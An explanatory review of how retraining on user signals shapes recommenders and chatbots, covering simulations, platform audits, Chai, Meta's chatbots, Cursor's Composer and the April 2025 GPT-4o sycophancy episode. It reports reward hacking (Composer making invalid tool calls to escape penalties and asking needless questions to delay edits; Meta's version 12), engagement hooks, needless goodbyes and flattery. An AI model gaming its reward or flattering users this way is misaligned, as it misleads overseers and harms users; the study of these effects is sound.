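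In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each round, a recommender trained on the ratings, suggested films and added those that users accepted to their profiles. With all three algorithms they tested, the average popularity of the suggested films rose, and the suggestions came from a smaller share of the catalogue. The mix of genres in users' profiles also moved away from where it had started. It moved further for women, who made up 28% of users, and their profiles came to resemble the original data, in which men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings.

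Mansoury and colleagues stress that the users' profiles changed, not their real tastes. In their simulation, the chance that a user accepted a film depended only on its rank. Users could not reject a film because they found it dull, so their behaviour could not correct the recommender's bias towards popular titles. Real users would reject at least some of the films they found dull.

### When the assumed user does the narrowing

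Other simulations, like Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, assume that recommendations change what people want. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models one user and a recommender that shows 5 out of 100 items at a time. For some items, the user's interest grew with each click and shrank each time the item was shown but ignored, by an amount that differed between items. Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed both its suggestions and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Random suggestions also shifted the user's interests, but much more slowly.

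A recommender that had information on which items were most self-reinforcing, and always showed those, drifted fastest. This strategy also maximised clicks in the long run. Recommenders that only matched the user's current interests drifted in the same direction, but more slowly. A system can therefore strengthen a self-reinforcing habit without planning ahead, although all the learning systems here were built to find items the user would click.

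This result follows largely from the assumption about the user. Jiang and colleagues proved that if a user's interest tends to grow once it is high and shrink once it is low, it will become extreme for any item the recommender keeps showing. They also studied a simpler case in which each showing moves interest back towards a middle level, as might happen with a user who tires of repetition, and found that interest then settles instead of becoming extreme.

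Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, modelled users who narrow their choices even without a recommender. These users don't know how much they will enjoy an item, but each item they try tells them something about similar ones. In one example, a user tries one of four items and finds it 0.5 points better than expected. The user's estimate rises by 0.25 points for the two closest items but only 0.125 for the most distant one, so the user next picks a close one. Recommendations counteract this narrowing by providing information about distant items. Each user's choices become more varied, but they also become more like other users' choices because users receive much of the same information.

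More recent simulations use richer data but have the same problem. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded from Amazon purchases that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on a few popular items. A few months later, the team revised its conclusion about each person's purchases. For *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), they simulated two years of Amazon shopping and of music listening on Last.fm, with eight algorithms that retrained every month. They also varied the share of choices that users made from the recommended list, called the adoption rate, from zero to 100%.

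At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates mostly had more varied consumption, clearly on Last.fm but only mildly on Amazon. But when the researchers followed users over time, variety fell at every adoption rate. They concluded that the gain in variety was an illusion and that the loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

This decline occurs even at an adoption rate of zero, when users never follow a recommendation, so the data do not support blaming the recommender. A more likely cause is how the simulated users choose for themselves, since they draw 80% of their options from items that are already popular with everyone or that they already consume often. The effect of recommendations is the difference in variety between users who follow them and users who don't at the same point in time. By this measure, recommendations mostly increase variety.

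The evidence that recommendations concentrate overall demand is stronger, but the effect varies with the algorithm and the market. On a scale from 0 (all items sell equally) to 1 (a single item takes all sales), one algorithm raised concentration on Amazon from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 with full adoption. In simulations of that algorithm, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased coffee sales by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Concentration changed little on Last.fm. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which recommending films by their content reduced concentration, while recommending films that similar users liked increased it.

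Researchers can address uncertainty about users by deliberately varying how simulated users behave. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) instructs some simulated users to seek out items that don't match their tastes and others to rely heavily on the recommender, which retrains after every round. This can show how much a result depends on user behaviour, but finding out which behaviour is common requires data from real people.

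### Audits of YouTube and Twitter

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, replayed real people's viewing histories to separate the recommender's influence from viewers' own preferences. They selected 125 histories, 93 of them from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed fixed rules, such as always playing the top sidebar suggestion.

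The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the real people had. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist viewer had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

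These findings are evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender, at least in its recent form, drives people towards political extremes. In 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm and said the change had cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, so the audit may describe a system YouTube had already corrected. The audit also measured partisanship, not whether recommendations keep people watching longer than they would like. The real viewers' choices were not independent of the recommender, since earlier suggestions may have shaped their tastes and led them to some of the 60 videos used for comparison.

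*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, that compared engagement with what users said they wanted. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement, including replies and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated both sets in random order and were not assigned to either feed. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one.

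| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, as an expression of partisan animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

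Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. Together, the results show that Twitter's ranking system increased use while barely improving how well the feed matched what users said they wanted, and that it made the match worse for political tweets. This is the clearest field evidence that optimising for engagement can select content that users would not choose on reflection.

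Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets per person by how much the person wanted to see them. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want therefore has its own bias, much as ratings of chatbots favour flattery.

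The audit covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether repeated retraining made the ranking favour angrier posts over time. The ranking's effects on readers may also have been brief. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months.

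### Why more use can mean less value

A company might increase use at users' expense even if it wanted to help them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The host sees only that the guest ate the crisps, and can't tell whether the guest loved them or was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

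In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's judgement counts as what the user really wants. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the user would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of triggering the impulse to consume one more. They call this quality moreishness.

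A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to the user. The second lasts p/(1 − p) items, and each costs the user W because the time is wasted. Adding the phases gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second quantity is negative, the user expects, on reflection, to regret the visit and stays away. The table shows the results of these formulas for invented numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

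| Content | q | p | Session length | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.800 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.833 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.800 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Much more moreish | 0.800 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.800 | 0.75 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but the user gets twice as much value in the second. A platform that ran A/B tests on session length alone would count both as equal improvements on the starting point. If the platform kept increasing moreishness, sessions would lengthen until the visit was worth nothing to the user, who would then quit abruptly. The platform would see little warning in return visits, because in this model the user keeps coming back as long as the visit has any value.

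Moreish content can be good for users. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If v in the example equals 1.5 + p, the user gets the most value at p = 0.55, with sessions of about 6 items. Sessions are longest at p = 0.87, where they last about 12 items and the user gains nothing. Longer sessions therefore indicate more value for the user only up to p = 0.55, after which value falls as sessions lengthen.

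The model applies fairly directly to a chatbot that finishes a letter and then adds a teaser. The turns spent writing the letter belong to the first phase, and the turns spent following up on the teaser belong to the second. De Freitas and colleagues found that a curiosity hook kept people chatting without making them expect more enjoyment, which fits the second phase. But typing a reply takes more effort than letting the next video play, so p may be lower for a chatbot than for a video feed, especially when the user came to complete a task.

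### How far the analogy goes

None of the simulations of narrowing shows that retraining makes people use a product more. Chaney and colleagues have every user choose exactly one item per step, and Barlacchi and colleagues copy the number of daily choices from the real data, so total use cannot rise in either simulation. It can rise in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, but only because they assume that clicking on some items makes the user want them more.

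Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, so the audit by Milli and colleagues is most relevant to chatbots trained on a similar signal, such as whether the user continues the conversation. It is less relevant to chatbots trained on ratings, and it provides almost no evidence about those trained only to imitate their own past conversations.

Even a recommender that aims only to predict people's choices displays its highest-scoring items, so an item chosen slightly more often in the logs can be shown much more often. A chatbot that samples its replies in proportion to their learned probabilities gives a slightly more common reply only slightly more often. The growing dominance of popular items in the simulations is therefore a poor guide to plain fine-tuning, but a better guide to methods that generate several replies and keep the highest-scoring one.

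A recommender also has to work with items that already exist, while a chatbot writes its own. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from a vast amount of content to a host who can engineer crisps to maximise how many the guests eat. The comparison fits a chatbot even better. Posts on a social network become more provocative only as their authors learn what the ranking rewards, but a single training run on an engagement signal can change how a chatbot writes. A chatbot could therefore go further than a recommender in maximising the same signal. The problem is also easier to fix in a chatbot, because a recommender cannot improve a bad video, whereas a developer can train a chatbot to write more useful replies.

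In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, adding new items to the catalogue fast enough could stop the drift, because the recommender never had to show the same item indefinitely. Writing new replies does not protect a chatbot in the same way, because a style such as the teaser can recur in millions of them. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, and a style of reply is such a category.

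Confounded logs are also a problem for chatbots, and possibly a worse one. A recommender usually displays several items together, so a click records a choice among them. A chatbot normally shows one reply, and the log does not record what the user would have done after a different one. Statistical corrections can give more weight to the outcomes of replies the old model rarely gave, but they cannot recover outcomes for replies it never gave.

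The narrowing of individual profiles applies less well to chatbots, because recommenders keep a separate profile for each user, while retraining a chatbot changes one set of weights that all users share. Only saved history, if there is any, differs between users. The drift of women's film profiles towards a mostly male average is a closer parallel. A chatbot retrained on pooled conversations could likewise move towards the habits of whichever users supply most of the data, including those who like to keep talking.

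The method of Hosseinmardi and colleagues may be more useful for studying chatbots than their findings are. A researcher could have bots send the opening messages of real conversations to successive releases of a chatbot. One bot would stop once it had what the original user asked for, and another would accept every offer to continue. The researcher could then count the extra turns and check whether they added anything the user needed, to see whether newer releases do more to keep people talking when they are ready to leave.

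## What four deployed systems learned from user signals

Live chatbots provide more direct evidence than recommender systems, and developers have published results for four systems that they optimised for user signals. Two of these, the companion app Chai and Meta's social characters, targeted engagement. Engagement was not the target when Meta trained its general assistant on heart reactions, or when Cursor trained a coding model on how users responded to its work.

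Each developer reported on its own product and chose what to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the live tests. None of the four compared training on its own logs with training on fresh data, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the feedback loop. They do show which behaviours became more common once a developer optimised for a particular signal.

### Chai: longer conversations and returning users

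On Chai, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to make these chatbots more engaging without paying annotators. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. At each turn it generated four candidate replies, and a reward model selected one to send.

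The researchers trained the reward model on logged replies, which they labelled by what users did next. In the simplest version, a reply was labelled good if the user wrote back and bad if the conversation ended there. A stricter version, which worked better, required at least two more messages from the user.

The researchers randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without the reward model. After training on 12 million logged replies, the version that predicted whether users would continue made conversations 51% longer. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 70%, but the largest increase in the detailed results is 54%, and that test also used a differently fine-tuned chatbot. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the increase, while a reward model ten times as large added only about 5.

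These averages leave out conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few ran to thousands and made the ordinary average too unstable to use. The results therefore provide little evidence about the heaviest users, for whom engagement-seeking might matter most.

A 30-day experiment on new users compared three labels. The table shows the change relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
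|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

At Chai, conversation length and retention both rose under every label, but the label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Predicting "no retry" raised retention twice as much as predicting continuation, although it barely lengthened conversations. The margins of error on those two retention figures, about 4.5 points each, do not overlap. The margins for "no retry" alone and for both labels together do overlap, so adding the continuation label may have made conversations longer without bringing more people back.

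The reason for the difference is unclear. All three reward models reduced retries by about the same amount, so fewer retries cannot explain it. Avoiding bad replies may matter more for retention than finding gripping ones. Chai's star ratings provide some indirect support for this. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect.

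Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer and return more often are enjoying themselves. They did not analyse how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones, or ask users whether they were glad to have spent the extra time. On an entertainment app, people may talk longer because the chatbot is more entertaining, so the results do not establish that it learned to seek engagement.

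Chai also never updated the chatbot itself in these experiments, which limited how much its behaviour could change. If 10% of candidate replies contain a hook, a set of four independent candidates has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of including at least one. Hooks therefore cannot exceed 34% of the replies sent, however highly the reward model scores them. If the developer fine-tuned the chatbot on those replies and selected again, the limit would rise to 81%. Irvine and colleagues proposed alternately retraining the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations, but left this for future work.

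### Meta's characters: repeated retraining for engagement

Meta ran the full cycle on its social chatbots, and Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it. The table shows the results of the week-long A/B test for each of the later versions. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the chatbots, and depth is how much they used them if they used them at all. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's, first on prompts from real users and then on prompts from internal testing.

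| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
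| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions raised both measures, and five of the gains on each measure were statistically significant. Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 let users ask for images, which accounts for its gain in breadth, and version 10 let the chatbot send images unprompted.

Depth can also rise when light users leave, because it excludes people who never used the chatbots during the test. This is unlikely to explain the largest gains in depth, since breadth rose in the same tests.

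#### Why Meta did not train directly on user signals

The main reward came from annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. The predictors of continuation and thumbs-up reactions mostly ranked versions the same way as that reward, but Nie and colleagues found them unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

One problem was when users gave feedback. They often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up predictor gave higher scores to wordy answers than to questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks and good night, so the predictor gave higher scores to flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

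A predictor could also score well by recognising the activity instead of judging the reply, because the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues say that using these predictors only to help select fine-tuning examples prevented over-optimisation, but they do not report an A/B test of this restriction alone.

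#### Version 12 and the ceiling on reward scores

The reward model scored Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, the highest rate of any release. But it did so on only 43.7% of internal prompts, and active users used the live chatbots 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably.

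This was reward hacking, but it reduced engagement. Optimising too hard for an imperfect measure of engagement can make a chatbot less engaging, so a developer who wants engagement has a reason to stop.

Meta responded by aiming for a win rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%. It also began to treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 increased engagement again and, according to Nie and colleagues, stayed within the limits.

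Their own figures only partly support this. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts, above the 65% ceiling, yet produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the ceiling and did well. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failed release more clearly, at 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the others. However, one failed release is too few to test either warning sign well.

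The ceiling also limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model, which is a different problem from engagement-seeking. A teaser that annotators found engaging and users replied to could spread without pushing the win rate above 65%.

#### Tone, emojis and copied habits

The share of the chatbots' replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, the last version with a published figure. The share that were preachy fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6. Average reply length rose from 52 tokens to 68 by version 8, then fell to 45 by version 15. The largest gains in engagement therefore came while replies were relatively short.

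The evidence on emojis is inconsistent. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, which they say they reversed by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. But in their table of results, only 16–17% of those versions' replies contain emojis, compared with 28% in version 1. The table has no figures for later versions, so it is hard to tell how large the rise was or how well the correction worked.

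In a separate, more informative experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that training could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the rise to the chatbot imitating the style of earlier turns in the logged conversations used as prompts. Another possibility is that the reward model gave higher scores to cheerful wording, which tends to come with emojis.

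If imitation was the cause, hooks could spread the same way, because a developer might build a reward model that ignores hooks and still train on conversation histories full of them. Meta responded by cleaning the histories as well as the reward. A program that removed stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from fine-tuning data and reinforcement-learning prompts helped reduce repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

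Meta also looks for such habits before they spread. It compares how often stylistic features, such as length, formatting, emojis and set phrases, appear in preferred versus rejected replies, and in replies that rejection sampling accepts versus discards. It then checks the chatbot's output after each stage of training. The same method could track teasers and empty offers, but Nie and colleagues do not report using it that way.

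Another safeguard is careful selection of the conversations used for training. Meta wanted to train its chatbot on prompts it handled badly, so it first considered choosing those with the lowest average reward scores. But longer conversations systematically scored lower, and this method over-represented romantic and other role-play prompts by a factor of four. Meta instead chose prompts on which the scores of alternative replies varied most. An apparently neutral search for weaknesses can therefore tilt training data towards long, intimate conversations.

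Before release, each version also had to pass automated tests for unsafe replies and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether the additional use was good for users, so their results do not show how much of it came from engagement-seeking.

#### What a tighter loop changed

One of Meta's A/B tests comes close to isolating part of the feedback loop. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Among live users, the first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second.

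Both sets of prompts came from deployed chatbots, so neither copy trained on fresh data. The reward also explicitly favoured engagement, so the test shows that a tighter loop can help a developer reach an engagement target, but not that the loop would create one by itself.

The reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' preferences in the October and November batches of live chats only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Reward models whose training data included each new batch were right 63–64% of the time on that batch. The conversations or the annotators' judgements had evidently changed, but the figures do not show how much of the change the chatbot caused.

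### Love reactions and needless goodbyes

Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, changed in a different way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* trained it to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. The paper chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the assistant.

Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers assembled a million logged replies, increased the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three copies of the assistant on a mix of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The copies differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every copy.

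In a live test with at least a million prompts per copy, the moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the high weight by 28%. The larger gain was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The analysis treated every prompt as independent, although one user could send many, so it probably overstates the precision of both results. The 9.7% gain was only just statistically significant.

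Both copies trained for hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", at the end of replies. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the high one. In one example, the assistant answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. In another, the user typed gibberish and the high-weight copy said goodbye turn after turn.

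People often give a heart as a friendly end to a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the assistant then said goodbye whether or not the user was ready to leave. A signal that correlates with retention across users can therefore favour replies that end conversations.

The researchers did not report how long conversations lasted or how many people returned in the live test, so the claim that conversations became shorter is an inference from the replies. Some of the change may have helped users, since a routine offer of further help often adds nothing. But answering a greeting with a goodbye clearly helps no one, and the high-weight copy also scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

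When the researchers lowered the weight on hearts to 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, and the helpfulness score fell by only about 4%. However, "bye" was still almost three times as common as in the baseline, and follow-up questions were still half as common. The researchers suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scored high on helpfulness, but they did not test this.

They also recommended using the heart predictor to help decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Across ten earlier versions that had not been trained on hearts, the predictor's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from live users. Choosing releases this way could also favor models that say goodbye more often, though the effect would be weaker than that of training on hearts.

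### Cursor: questions that avoided a penalty

Cursor's users want working code and have little reason to prolong a conversation. The company's code editor includes Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code at the user's request. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product became Grok Build that November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

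*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trained Composer on live use. The company turned users' responses into rewards, updated the model, tested it for regressions and released it, sometimes several times a day. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that remained in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

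The same process also produced two forms of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer could avoid the negative reward it normally received for failing a task by making such a call. It began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

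The second form lengthened the exchange, although Composer was not rewarded for adding turns or keeping the user's attention. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score. Asking a question instead avoided that risk, and Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits.

A simplified reward from another Cursor product makes the incentive easier to see. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the company's autocomplete model with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

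0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. Suppose, as an illustration, that Composer's edits received the same rewards and its questions received 0. An edit with a 15% chance of acceptance would average −0.10, so asking a question would score better even if the answer could not help. A penalty of 0.15 per question would make the edit score better in this case, but it would also discourage some useful questions.

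The autocomplete model, called Tab, became less intrusive under this kind of reward. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab can avoid a penalty by showing nothing, but Composer has to respond to a request, and one way it avoided the penalty was by asking a question.

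Some of Composer's questions were surely useful. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous. They noticed the problem by monitoring how often it made edits, and they warn that this rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. They then changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour. They do not report how they changed the reward, how large the effect was, how many questions were unnecessary or how many turns these added.

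Even so, this is the closest of the four cases to accidental engagement-seeking. A question that only postpones an edit fits the definition, because it adds a turn without helping the user. The cause was a flaw in the reward, which could have produced the same behaviour in a simulated environment with no feedback loop. Frequent retraining on live use mainly affected how quickly the behaviour could grow and how quickly Cursor could notice it.

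Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will object to it. This protection works only if their objections affect the reward. A user who patiently answers a needless question may produce no negative signal.

### Why the direction depends on where the signal falls

These systems drifted in different directions partly because their signals came at different points in a conversation. Suppose the chatbot helping a tenant with the deposit letter asks which country the tenant lives in, drafts the letter, shortens it on request, and then wishes the tenant luck.

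A continuation label marks the first three replies as good and the last as bad, because the user answers all but the last. Training on it favours replies that keep the conversation open. The user is most likely to give a heart to the good wishes, so training on hearts favours farewells. The user is more likely to give a thumbs-up to the finished letter than to the question about the country, so training on thumbs-ups favours answering without asking questions first. If the only penalty is for a bad draft, training favours asking more questions before drafting.

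Chai offers the best comparison within a single product. Users can retry any reply, early or late in a conversation, and using the "no retry" label barely changed conversation length. Using the continuation label, which penalises only replies near the end, made conversations much longer. The other systems fit the pattern, but they differ in their users, purposes and training methods, so they can't show what causes it. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on the same logs, each with signals from a different point in the conversation.

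These methods give most of the credit or blame to the reply nearest the signal, so the signal's timing matters. A developer could instead judge the outcome and share the credit among all the replies that contributed to it. If the tenant recovered the deposit, the question about the country would then get credit along with the letter.

Coding tools can measure something close to this, because they can check whether users keep the code. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot autocomplete for the share of suggestions that users accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on this share could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company also began optimising for how much accepted text stayed in the code, and reports a 20% increase in that measure.

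Return visits come later still, but they do not directly measure benefit to users. *SAGE* (2026) describes a live chatbot whose developers choose its written instructions by how many users return the next day, after excluding candidate instructions that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. A next-day signal does not inherently favor early or late replies, but it could still reward a teaser about tomorrow's conversation as much as useful help.

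The table compares the four systems. "Direction" refers to changes in the chatbot's behaviour or in how much people used it.

| System | Main signal | Training method | Live result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | User continues, or does not retry | Reward model selects one of four replies; chatbot unchanged | Day-30 retention up 12% with the continuation label and 25% with "no retry" | Longer conversations, especially with the continuation label |
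| Meta's characters | Annotators' judgements of engagement, with some use of predicted continuation and thumbs-up | Repeated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Both breadth and depth rose in six of eight releases | More use and a more positive tone |
| Meta AI | Love reactions | Reinforcement learning, with helpfulness and safety as additional rewards | Up to 28% more Love reactions | Fewer follow-up questions and more goodbyes |
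| Cursor's Composer | Users' responses to its edits | Reinforcement learning in cycles of about five hours | 2.3% more edits kept and 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups | More clarifying questions until Cursor changed the reward |

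## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation of the episode based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

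One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a more worrying reply that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

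### A new reward for users' ratings

For each update, OpenAI's engineers separately test many small changes to training and then combine them. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI uses several rewards in reinforcement learning, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply, and how it weights them affects what the model learns. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what that signal measured.

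Invented numbers show how individually harmless changes could combine to do this. Suppose that adding flattery to a reply lowers its primary score by 0.2 and raises its ratings score by 0.5. If the ratings score has 20% of the weight and the primary score has 80%, flattery changes the total by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2, or −0.06, so training discourages it. If the ratings score has 30% of the weight, the change is +0.01, so training encourages it. If that weight started at 10%, training would still discourage flattery after one increase of ten percentage points, but would encourage it after two.

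The accounts differ in how firmly they blame the ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account in May was more cautious, calling the diagnosis an early assessment and saying that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. It added that saved memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more definite internal finding, that the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

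### Why OpenAI released it

Engineers created many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best results on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The share of people who returned each day or week had by then become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

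OpenAI's account is consistent with this but less specific. OpenAI says that its A/B tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, among other things, and that the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The offline test results also generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

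The warnings about HH came from people who had talked to the model. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described a vaguer warning. It said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A specific objection would have been harder to dismiss than a general feeling that something was wrong. On either account, OpenAI released the model despite a warning. The company said it did so because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

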